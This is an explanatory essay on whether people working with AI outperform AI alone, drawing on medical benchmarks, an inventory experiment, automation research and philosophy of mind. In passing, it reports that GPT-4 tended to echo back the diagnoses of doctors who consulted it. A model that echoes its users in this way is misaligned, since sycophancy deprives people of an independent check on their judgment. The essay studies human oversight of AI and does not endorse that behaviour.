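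### Doctors and two generations of models

Chess took decades to go from human-machine teams being useful to games almost always ending in draws. OpenAI may have recorded a similar change in medicine within months. In 2025 it published HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers health questions, and had doctors write answers with and without a model's answers to work from. It repeated the exercise with newer models, so the comparison helps show whether people still contribute as the models improve.

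The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors who edited answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved them, while doctors writing unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, seven months later, doctors no longer improved the answers when they worked from those of OpenAI's stronger models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and roughly tied with the AI alone.

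The scoring probably exaggerates the change. HealthBench grades each answer against a long list of criteria that doctors wrote, covering qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication. Such a list rewards thoroughness, as the scoring did in the GPT-4 trials, and a doctor who cuts an answer down to the one thing the patient needs to know may lose marks for it. GPT-4.1 also did the grading, so one of the models under test was grading its own answers. OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, but that doesn't rule out a bias toward answers like its own. Still, the same scoring did detect an improvement when doctors edited the older models' answers.

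### Lost orders

In a 2026 experiment by Baek and colleagues, people working with a language model clearly outperformed the model alone. The 69 participants played a classroom game in which they managed a shop's stock of one product. In each round they decided how much to order, earned money on what they sold, and paid to store what was left. Deliveries could be late, and in one version some orders never arrived. The products and sales figures came from the fashion retailer H&M.

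An established formula recommended an order quantity in every round. In one set-up, the participant saw this recommendation and decided how much to order. In another, the participant also saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had already factored in the formula's recommendation. In a third, the model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four rounds. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without a participant. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without storing anything, which is practically impossible.

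| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People who had the model's advice and made the final decision scored 0.534. Baek and colleagues compare this with 0.484, the average of the better of the person's and the model's scores for each product. The gain is about 10% and very unlikely to be due to chance.

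In the paper, "human alone" means a person advised by the formula, on the grounds that companies already work this way. The experiment therefore never measured unaided people and doesn't strictly meet the three-arm test. The comparison with AI alone doesn't have this problem, because the model had the formula's advice both with and without a person. Adding a person raised the score from 0.482 to 0.534.

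The people and the model performed about equally well alone, which is when other studies also found synergy. The result also rests on only three products. The researchers then used a stricter measure, comparing each team with whichever of its two members did better alone. On that measure, the average gain was clear for one product and could be zero for the other two. They calculate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either the person or the model would have done alone.

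Some of the human gain came from cases much like Meehl's broken leg. When an order went missing, the formula kept counting it as stock in transit and recommended ordering too little. The model sometimes detected the loss, but sometimes it followed the formula anyway. In those cases, participants ordered more than the model advised. They also adjusted for sudden jumps in demand and for the seasons, ordering fewer blazers in summer.

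The model was already doing much of this work. In the researchers' larger tests without people, the formula alone scored 0.154 when deliveries were unpredictable, while the model with the formula's advice scored 0.385. The researchers conclude that people improved on the model through the same kind of reasoning the model used to improve on the formula. That explains why the team worked, but it also makes the team's advantage look fragile. If a stronger model detected every lost order, participants would have one less thing to correct. Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, inexpensive model and was not Google's strongest even at its release.

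### Proofs and programs in late 2026

Stronger models have already changed what people do in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had sought for decades. In a statement that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they say OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

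Here the machine had the ideas and the three researchers looked for mistakes, the reverse of a grandmaster planning a game while a computer looks out for blunders. Because the proof was already correct, their checking may have added nothing on a measure that counts only right answers. But it would have caught an error if there had been one, and nobody else can safely build on a result until somebody has checked it. Even checking may not always need people, since software can verify a proof written in a formal language.

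In software, people seem to be involved more often. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An engineer may have to explain what a change is for, or stop an AI that is solving the wrong problem.

That figure is sometimes better evidence of how people work than of how much they add. It counts a one-line correction the same as a complete redesign, and there was no comparison with the AI making the same changes by itself. It suggests that writing code can be separated from deciding what the code should do, and that AI has taken over much more of the writing than of the deciding.

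### Will people run out of things to add?

According to avturchin's (2018) summary in *Gwern about centaurs*, the writer Gwern predicts that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because people soon become "only a liability". Edwards expects accounting, medicine and law to come under stress within a decade, much as correspondence chess has.

Chess is better evidence for the direction of Gwern's forecast than for its deadline. Kasparov first played with a computer at his side in 1998, and a human-led team was still winning in 2014, though its hardware may have helped. A commenter on avturchin's post objected that we can learn little about the rest of human work from a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, if so, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen shouldn't have held up freestyle chess as a model for other fields. That is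 a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection. An engineer who no longer writes code can still decide what to build, whereas a chess player whose moves are no longer needed can't change the goal of the game.

Nielsen bases his forecast on that difference. He separates judgment (deciding how to do a task) from agency (deciding what task to do). He expects the value of human judgment to fall quickly, first for people of ordinary skill and later for the very best, and he advises people to move to setting goals and managing strategy. He says that agency remains essential only "for now".

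The inventory game offers a small test of this advice. Some participants moved from judgment towards strategy by giving the model guidance every four rounds. Their teams scored 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 the model scored alone. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped, whereas similar participants added a good deal when they made each decision themselves. Baek and colleagues warn that a better model or a better way of giving guidance could change this. The participants were also guiding the model through a task someone else had set, which is different from choosing the task.

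In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) make the most optimistic forecast, that the future of AI in many fields will centre on "centaurs", models that combine algorithms with human intuition. In research with the Mayo Clinic on predicting which transplant patients would return to hospital, an algorithm did much better than the best human expert, and adding the experts' intuition improved it further. However, a centaur as Saghafian and Idan define it doesn't require people to work alongside the model, because people can contribute while it is being trained. They argue that language models are already largely centaurs, because companies train them on people's judgments of their answers. Their forecast could therefore come true even in a hospital where an AI makes every diagnosis without a doctor's involvement.

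## What does the claim assume about how thinking is divided?

Saghafian and Idan's centaurs include the people who trained the algorithm, whereas a clinical trial counts only the people who can change its answers. Whether a team has beaten an AI working alone therefore depends on where we draw the line between the person's thinking and the machine's. People who say that human reasoning combined with AI beats AI alone usually leave this line unstated, and they tend to assume five things:

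1. People and machines have lasting strengths, so each can do the work it does best.
2. A person reasons as well, and as independently, with an AI as without one.
3. She can tell when the AI is wrong.
4. She adds reasoning, rather than information the AI lacks, a goal, or the authority to decide.
5. The AI in the comparison works without human help.

All five are doubtful, but the claim doesn't need all of them.

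### A list of strengths from 1951

In 1951, ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on how people and machines should share the work of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues), listed what each did better.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
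| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from data to a new principle | Doing many things at once |
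| Exercising judgment | |

Nine years later, Licklider (1960) proposed a similar division in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He predicted augmentation, meaning that the partnership would think much more effectively than "man alone", but he didn't claim that it would always beat a machine working alone. He was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected an interim in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. Using an Air Force study group's forecast, he put the interim's length at 15 years, then added that it might be 10 or 500.

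Fitts and colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. People no longer clearly outperform machines at several of the human strengths on their list. CheXpert recognised patterns in chest X-rays better than most of the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, and GPT-4 recalled the relevant medicine well enough to outscore doctors on written cases. GPT-6.2 Astra did the creative part of developing the spanning-tree method by finding the main ideas, and three researchers checked the deductions, which is close to the reverse of the 1951 division.

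Even an up-to-date list of what people and machines each do better would not tell us how to combine them, according to Dekker and Woods (2002) in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) summarises their argument. The lists are based on the idea that automation is substitution, where a machine takes over some of the steps and the workflow stays the same. Dekker and Woods reply that automation changes the work itself, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than who does what.

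In the chest X-ray example, seeing the AI's probability gave the radiologist a new task, which was to work out how much of the AI's evidence she had already counted. The radiologists seem to have done this badly. A list of strengths would leave this task out. It would credit the AI with accurate image reading and the radiologist with knowing the patient's history, and we might then expect the two together to have both.

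Dividing up the work can still be useful. In the Swedish screening trial, dividing the reading according to the AI's risk score led to more detected cancers and less work. The trial measured the results of the whole arrangement, which a list of strengths can only help predict.

Another weakness of lists is that they describe what people can do by themselves. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann separated people's ability to solve problems alone from their ability to solve them with an AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers and the difficulty of the questions. A model with two separate abilities predicted the answers clearly better than a model with one. People who were better at working out what someone else knows or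 intends (theory of mind) tended to be better at solving problems with the AI, but not alone.

Riedl and Weidmann estimated that someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero gained nothing from access to the AI. The interval around that estimate runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which is wide given that people's gains on one set of questions averaged 0.80, so it is weak evidence about any particular person. The evidence that the two abilities are separate is stronger. It suggests that a hospital can't find the best people to work with an AI just by picking those who diagnose best without one, but it doesn't show that the best collaborators, working with the AI, would outperform the AI alone.

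A team has a chance of beating an AI as long as the person is right in some cases where that AI is wrong, so the claim doesn't require people to have lasting strengths over AI. But a trial that finds such cases can't show that they will still exist when a better model arrives.

### Skills that depend on use

Someone who can correct an AI today may be less able to do so after working with it for years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem among people who supervised automated factories and aircraft and had to take over when something went wrong.

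She gives several reasons why operators may do this badly. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect as a beginner would. Knowledge is also harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once. An alarm usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had little practice.

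Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their supervisors had acquired by running plants manually, which the next generation would not have.

The same concern applies to the trials with doctors, because most of the participants must have learned to diagnose before chatbots could help them. The trials therefore measure what AI adds to skills that people acquired without it. They don't show whether doctors who train with AI from the start might have weaker diagnostic skills of their own or might be better at working with it.

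Even a modest loss of skill would make it harder for a doctor to improve on the AI. The invented doctor, who is right on 74% of cases, needed a selectivity of 3.2 to beat the AI if their errors were independent, meaning that when they disagreed, she had to keep her right answers 3.2 times as often as her wrong ones. If years of relying on the AI lowered her own accuracy to 68%, she could correct 68 of the AI's errors in 1,000 cases instead of 74, and the cases in which only she is wrong would rise from 234 to 288. She would then need a selectivity of 4.2.

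The comparison with a factory is imperfect because Bainbridge's operators might watch a machine for a whole shift, while a doctor who uses a chatbot still questions patients and makes decisions, so she gets more practice. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors' unaided performance can drop after they start using AI, but other changes could explain the drop.

A person can also keep her skill but lose her independent judgment. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may look mainly for evidence that supports it. She can also influence the AI, as when GPT-4 echoed the doctors who had asked it for a second opinion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends that designers of human–AI research teams decide when to collect independent judgments before the partners communicate.

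But full independence would rule out working together. Ferrario and colleagues hold that complementarity requires the person and the AI to exchange information, and the result may be an answer that neither started with. They can keep some independence and still exchange information if each records an answer before they discuss the case. The claim allows the person's reasoning to change, but she must still be able to reach a right answer when the AI has offered a wrong one.

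### Checking a better machine

Many organisations that use AI give the machine the work and ask a person to check it. Fitts and colleagues recommended the opposite, that machines should monitor people, because they thought people were poor monitors who grow bored and inattentive when little happens. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping traffic moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, expected some readers to question this advice and noted that researchers could test it.

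Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Radiologists in the German screening study faced a similar task when they read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, because very few of those mammograms showed cancer. The study's late alerts instead followed the advice of Fitts and colleagues, because the AI checked the radiologist.

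A factory installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than an operator can, using more information and applying its criteria more precisely. Bainbridge also argues that an operator whose judgment wasn't good enough to make those decisions can't know which of the computer's decisions to accept, and calls this "an impossible task". *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) raises the same problem for designers who use AI tools.

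Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. If a radiologist looks at a scan and disagrees with a more accurate AI, her second reading is a less reliable opinion about the same image. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone who could never have found the factors of a large number can check them by multiplying them together. A doctor who could not have thought of a rare disease may be able to order a blood test that confirms it or rules it out. In these cases, the checker can be much less capable than the machine, provided she has time to check and the test is reliable.

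Easy checks also help only with some errors. A blood test can rule out the disease the AI named, but it won't necessarily reveal the one the AI missed. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. Designers often regarded gradual decline under overload, such as switchboard operators putting fewer calls through, as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge thought machines should not imitate it, because a gradual failure is harder to notice. A language model's errors are also hard to notice when its wrong answers are worded as confidently as its right ones.

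If a person can't detect the errors of an AI that is more accurate than she is, she can match its accuracy simply by accepting everything it recommends. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this raises the question of why she should be involved at all, other than for ethical or legal reasons.

When a person makes the final decision and the AI is the stronger partner, the claim depends on the person's ability to detect and correct the AI's errors. They don't need to detect errors if a formula based on past cases combines their answer with the AI's.

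### The doctor who has seen the patient

Suppose an elderly woman has been confused for a week. A model reads her notes, which list her medicines and blood results, and suggests that a new sleeping pill is to blame. Her doctor saw her drag her left foot as she walked into the room, which nobody has written down. The doctor orders a brain scan, and it shows a bleed. The doctor and the model together reached the right diagnosis, which the model alone had missed.

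We could find out what the doctor contributed by adding the dragging foot to the notes and running the model again. If the model now recommends a scan, she contributed an observation. If it still gives the sleeping pill as the cause, she also interpreted the observation better than the model did.

A trial could do this for every patient. Suppose the model scores 80% with the notes alone, doctors score 78% without the model, and doctors using it score 87%. That meets the definition of synergy. But suppose the model scores 89% when it is also given everything the doctors saw and heard. Then the doctors' observations were valuable, but nothing suggests that the doctors reasoned about them better than the model would have. Without this additional test, readers could easily credit the whole seven-point lead over the AI to human judgment.

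In the house-price experiment, having a photograph that the AI lacked was enough for weaker participants to improve on the AI. Fitts and colleagues similarly thought that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, so they gave some decisions to pilots and others to controllers on the ground. The pilot knows about ice on the wings and the remaining fuel, while the controller knows about the weather and traffic over a wide area. This division doesn't require either of them to be the better reasoner, and it may no longer make sense if the aircraft can send the pilot's information to the ground.

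Information and reasoning can't always be separated. The doctor may have watched the woman walk because she already suspected a problem in the brain, in which case her reasoning led to the observation. Some impressions are also hard to put into words. A doctor may sense that a patient looks very ill without being able to say why, and that impression may lose much of its value when typed.

A person can also contribute a goal. If the woman would rather avoid surgery, even at some risk to her life, her preference affects which treatment is right for her. That preference is not medical reasoning, and a more capable model could not deduce it from a scan. Most trials can't detect this contribution because the researchers decide beforehand what counts as a good answer.

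A person can also contribute authority. A doctor who signs an AI's recommendation without changing it may make it legally valid and take responsibility for it, but her signature doesn't make the team more accurate.

Descriptions of good teamwork often combine these contributions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, Anita Williams Woolley wants AI to extend people's attention, memory and reasoning while people supply "context, judgment, and accountability". Context is largely information, judgment is reasoning, and accountability goes with authority. Of the three, a better model is most likely to replace human judgment. A model can also supply context once somebody records it, but greater accuracy alone doesn't make it accountable.

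Woolley was describing a framework she helped to write, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026). It treats reasoning, memory and attention as processes that people and AI can share. A person can therefore help without having a better answer than the AI, for instance by directing its attention to something it has ignored and leaving the reasoning to it. Like Fitts, Gonzalez and colleagues recommend dividing up roles, but they also recommend continuous training and evaluation, which would help to show whether the division still works.

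Their paper offers a framework and design principles but doesn't test whether such teams perform better. They assume that the main challenge is how to structure collaboration between people and AI, and no longer whether it will happen. That is a reasonable starting point for an organisation that has already decided to keep people involved. An organisation that is still deciding needs to know whether the best available team beats the AI alone, which the framework can't establish.

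The claim that people and AI together outperform AI alone can be true even if the people contribute only an observation and no reasoning. Few of the trials were designed to test the stronger claim that human reasoning causes the improvement.

### Who prepared the case?

In the trials with written cases, the AI worked alone only in the sense that nobody changed its answer. Before it answered, a patient had decided to see a doctor, the doctor had chosen what to ask and examine, and other staff had run the tests. Someone then wrote up the case and left out whatever seemed irrelevant. In Goh's first trial, the researchers also refined the prompt. Afterward, doctors graded the AI's answer using a guide that listed the findings and next steps that deserved credit.

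Licklider's study of his own work suggests how much preparation can matter. In 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs, but saw the relationship as soon as they were finished. He was the only subject, and warned that he might not be typical. But if diagnosis is similar, giving a model a written case tests only the last step, because someone has already done the preparation.

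Licklider wanted machines to do the preparation and people to have the insights. In a trial with written cases, people do the preparation and the model produces the insight instead. The AI does score highly, but that doesn't show it could have gathered the facts. When members of the public had to describe a medical problem to a chatbot themselves, they named a relevant condition far less often than the same models did when given a description written by a doctor.

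Automation has long depended on this kind of work. Bainbridge quotes Bibby and colleagues (1975), who observed that even highly automated electricity networks need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them, so automated systems "still are man-machine systems". Fitts and colleagues pointed out that automation doesn't remove every source of human error, because a technician who calibrates an automatic system wrongly can cause the same accident as an operator who makes a mistake at the controls.

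The AI-alone arm is still meaningful. The doctors in these trials had help too, since they read the same prepared cases and used textbooks and websites that other people had written. Because everyone started from the same case, the comparison is a fair test of whether involving a doctor in the final answer helps, but not of whether a hospital could manage without doctors, since the hospital would also have to replace whoever examined the patient.

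Defenders of human involvement can also misuse this point. If "AI alone" meant an AI that had never depended on any human work, it would have no patient records and probably no training data, and almost any team would beat it. The claim would then be true but useless for deciding whether a doctor should review the AI's diagnosis. The AI's reliance on a doctor's examination is a good reason to have her examine patients, but it isn't evidence that she should also be able to overrule the AI. The AI in the comparison can therefore depend on human work, as long as it is clear which human work both sides share and which work only the team adds.

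### When everyone asks the same model

Even if one person and one AI make a good team, it doesn't follow that everyone should work that way. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) shows in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a group of researchers can do badly even when each of them makes a sensible choice.

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, so each of them chooses it. But only model building would have worked, and they have still not found the structure.

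In Kitcher's simplest version, each new person on a method raises its chance of success, but by less than the person before. Suppose there are ten scientists. Method A would have a 50% chance of success with unlimited staff and method B a 40% chance, and at most one of them can work. If $n$ scientists use method A and the rest use method B, one of Kitcher's formulas gives

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5\,(1 - e^{-0.2n}) + 0.4\,(1 - e^{-0.2(10-n)})$$

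The 0.2 sets how quickly each method responds to extra people.

| Scientists on method A | Scientists on method B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 43% |
| 9 | 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 4 | 57% |
| 0 | 10 | 35% |

A scientist working alone would have a 9.1% chance of success with method A and 7.3% with method B, so she should choose A. But if all ten scientists in a group reason this way, the group's chance is 43%, when it could have been 57%. The tenth person on method A adds only 1.5 percentage points, but would add 7.3 as the first person on method B.

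Kitcher then supposes the scientists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. When all ten use method A, each has a 4.3% chance of the prize, and one who switches to method B has a 7.3% chance. Scientists keep switching until six use A and four use B, at which point nobody can improve their chances by switching. With these numbers, selfish scientists reach the best division for the group, while the high-minded scientists, who all choose the better method, do not.

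This result depends on Kitcher's assumptions. He shows that a large community can get stuck on one method if the alternative makes little progress until enough people work on it, because one person who switches achieves too little. He also assumes that scientists know each method's chances of success, which real scientists can only guess. But Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, also found value in a mixture of approaches. Mavericks in their model made the scientists who follow others more productive, so a mixed group was ideal in many fields.

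A shared AI model can create the same conflict Kitcher described, though he was not writing about AI. Suppose a panel of five doctors votes on yes-or-no diagnoses. Each doctor is right 74% of the time, and their errors are independent. They can all consult a model that is right 82% of the time, with errors independent of the doctors'. Any doctor who copies the model becomes more accurate.

| Doctors who copy the model | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the panel's majority vote |
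|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 88.6% |
| One | 75.6% | 90.3% |
| Two | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| All five | 82% | 82% |

The panel does best when one doctor copies the model. If all five copy it, each doctor is eight points more accurate than before, but the panel is almost seven points less accurate because it now counts one opinion five times. A trial that tested the doctors individually would show that copying the model helped each of them.

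Real doctors share training and make some of the same mistakes, so a real panel would gain less from voting. How many doctors should copy the model also depends on how accurate it is. If the model were right 90% of the time, the panel would do best with two doctors copying it, and would be right 92.5% of the time, compared with 90% if all five copied it. If the model were right 99% of the time, all five should copy it.

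This can happen even when people don't copy a model outright. Guo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lorenz and others, which found that social influence made people's judgments less diverse and could make a group less accurate. Consulting the same model could have a similar effect on doctors who believe they are making up their own minds.

A hospital could protect some of that diversity by asking a few doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the model's answer, or by using models that make different mistakes. Those doctors would probably score lower than colleagues who accepted the model's advice, so a hospital that judged doctors individually might stop the practice even though it made the panel more accurate.

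## When a person accepts an AI's answer, whose reasoning is it?

A hospital that judges doctors only by how often they are right can't tell a copied diagnosis from a reasoned one. Suppose a man has felt exhausted for months. He has lost weight, his skin has darkened, and his blood contains too little sodium and too much potassium. He has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones. Imagine three doctors who each have his notes and the same AI, and who all enter the right diagnosis:

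- Dr Singh signs the AI's answer without reading it.
- Dr Cho works out her own diagnosis, then looks at the AI's and finds that they agree.
- Dr Lopez asks the AI for five possible causes, in no particular order, and reasons her way to one. Depression wouldn't change the man's blood, and kidney failure would show up in tests that are normal. Only Addison's disease explains everything.

A trial would give all three the same score. But if we asked them to explain the diagnosis, Cho and Lopez could do it at once, while Singh would have to start from the beginning. Cho and Lopez know, for instance, that when the adrenals fail, the pituitary gland releases a hormone that also darkens the skin.

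That knowledge matters when the AI makes a mistake. The next patient is a woman with the same exhaustion and low sodium, and the AI again answers Addison's disease. But her skin is pale and her potassium is normal, because the fault is in her pituitary gland. Singh signs off on the answer. Cho has a chance of catching the error, because her own diagnosis may differ. Lopez has good reason to doubt that this is Addison's disease, but if the AI's list leaves out pituitary disease, she may choose another wrong answer from it.

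Cho and Lopez therefore understand more than Singh and are better able to catch an error. It is harder to say whether they are better justified in believing the diagnosis, or how much credit each doctor deserves for it.

### Believing on someone else's reasons

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though few have examined the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that such beliefs can be rational. If I have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then I have good reasons to believe it, even if I could never follow the expert's reasons. Otherwise we would have to call many of everyone's beliefs irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

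Hardwig goes further and says that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who reads up on his illness and overrules his doctor has kept his independence, but his belief is now probably less reliable. He can ask other doctors whether his doctor is any good, but then he is relying on them.

By this argument, Singh may be justified. If he knows that the AI has been right in 90% of cases like this one, and that he is right in 74%, he has better grounds for trusting its answer than his own. If he signs only because he is late for lunch and the answer is right, he is lucky rather than justified. Knowing the AI's record would matter more to his justification than reading its answer.

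But Hardwig's experts are people who have carried out an inquiry, and he insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who holds the evidence. It isn't clear that a language model qualifies as such an expert. Hider, Wright and Needle (2026), in *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)*, warn that there may be no traceable chain of clinical reasoning behind an AI's output, and want clinicians to have more "reach" into how it arrives at its answers. If the AI has no reasons in Hardwig's sense, Singh's chain of trust doesn't end with anyone who has them.

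Hardwig advises laymen to defer, but Cho is a doctor and may have noticed something that isn't in the notes. Hardwig allows even laymen to resist an expert who is biased or gives in to pressure. GPT-4 tends to repeat doctors' own diagnoses back to them, which is a similar reason to discount an AI's agreement.

He also observes that the case for a claim gets no stronger when another person accepts it on authority. Singh's signature adds no evidence, so each diagnosis she signs is still 90% likely to be right. Cho's agreement does add evidence. Suppose Cho and the AI err independently, and name the same disease whenever both are wrong. Out of 1,000 patients, they agree on 692 and are right about 666 of those, or 96%. On the other 308, where they disagree, the AI is right only 76% of the time, so Cho's check identifies the patients whose diagnosis needs another look.

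The benefit shrinks if Cho and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If both were wrong about 60 patients instead of 26, they would be right 92% of the time when they agreed. If she read the AI's answer first and let it sway her, her agreement could be worth hardly more than Singh's.

### Otto's notebook

Hardwig assumes that the expert and the person who trusts him have separate minds. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga goes there too, but she remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this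 before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

Their main premise is that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens outside the head. Tetris players, for example, can turn a falling block on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, but need about a second to turn it in their minds. They sometimes turn it on the screen just to find out whether it will fit.

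If an AI could play the same role for a doctor that the notebook plays for Otto, its reasoning would be partly the doctor's own. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear, though they call the fourth arguable.

| Otto and his notebook | A doctor and a chatbot |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | True only of a doctor who uses it for nearly every patient |
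| He can get the information without difficulty | Often true, but the answer depends on how well she describes the case |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | True of Singh, but not of Cho or Lopez |
| He accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there | False, because the chatbot composes a new answer |

Otto doesn't lose his beliefs when he can't use his notebook in the shower, just as Inga doesn't lose hers when she falls asleep. A long loss of access would be more serious, and New Scientist reports that Clark worries about people who extend their minds with online services that could become unavailable.

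The third feature is more of a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a careful user shouldn't accept a language model's output automatically, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". By that reasoning, Singh, who did no thinking about this patient, has the best claim to have the AI as part of his mind. Even his claim is doubtful, because he never read the answer. Clark and Chalmers ask whether a person believes what is on a page before reading it, and leave the question open.

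The fourth feature helps explain why automatic acceptance is reasonable for Otto but risky for Singh. Otto accepted the address when he wrote it down, so he doesn't need to check it on the way to the museum. Nobody has checked the chatbot's new answer. If we drop the fourth feature because it is arguable and keep the third, we allow automatic acceptance without the earlier acceptance that safeguards Otto.

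Clark seems to have seen a need for some replacement. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that generative AI can in principle be part of an extended mind, but called for "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. Singh could practise some of this without reading every answer, for instance by auditing a sample each month and not using the AI for conditions it often gets wrong.

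Many philosophers reject the extended mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the rival "embedded" view, on which tools can support thinking without being part of anyone's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that critics have disputed where support ends and the mind begins since at least 2001. Chatbots also do more than Otto's notebook, which gives him an address but leaves him to work out what to do with it. *The extended hollowed mind* points out that language models can perform integrative reasoning, such as synthesis and evaluation, as well as retrieve facts.

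It may also matter who starts the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy with the help of passages from his work. They asked whether the store of passages was an extension of the language model, much as the notebook is of Otto. One doubt was that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas a separate app fetched the passages and sent them to the model. We could equally well call the model an extension of the app. (The three disagree about how much this matters.)

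They asked about the model's mind, not its user's, but the same doubt applies to Singh. If hospital software sends every patient's notes to the AI and then prompts him to sign, he didn't start the process and doesn't change its result. He seems to be part of the software's routine more than the software is part of his mind. Clark has held that the human organism remains at the core of extended thinking, but *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and considers machines that extend their own processing through people. Lopez is closer to Otto, because she asked the question and used the answer for her own purpose.

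### How a cockpit remembers

The extended-mind argument is about what counts as part of one person's mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that researchers on distributed cognition instead study how people and tools share the work. In a classic example, *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes the crew of an MD-80 airliner preparing to land.

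As the plane slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings before it falls below a safe speed, which depends on the plane's weight. For 122,000 pounds, a printed card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the panels in and a landing speed of 128 knots with them fully out. The crew put the card where both pilots can see it, then slide small markers called speed bugs to the matching speeds on each airspeed dial. The pilots then don't have to remember the numbers, because they can see when the needle approaches a marker.

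Hutchins argues that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that the markers don't improve the pilots' own memories. He adds that even a complete theory of individual memory wouldn't explain how the cockpit remembers. He took the same approach to navigation on a ship's bridge in his 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*.

If diagnosis works like this, the human and the AI aren't two reasoners whose contributions we can add together, because the AI changes the doctor's job, as Dekker and Woods argued automation does in general. The invented doctor is right 74% of the time alone, the AI 90%, and the doctor using the AI 82%. Removing the AI lowers the pair's accuracy by eight points, and removing the doctor raises it by eight. Those two effects add up to zero, so we can't use them to divide the 82% into a human share and a machine share.

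A three-arm trial is still valid on this view, since it compares whole arrangements and doesn't require dividing the credit within any of them. A hospital can use it to learn which arrangement is most accurate, but not who did the reasoning.

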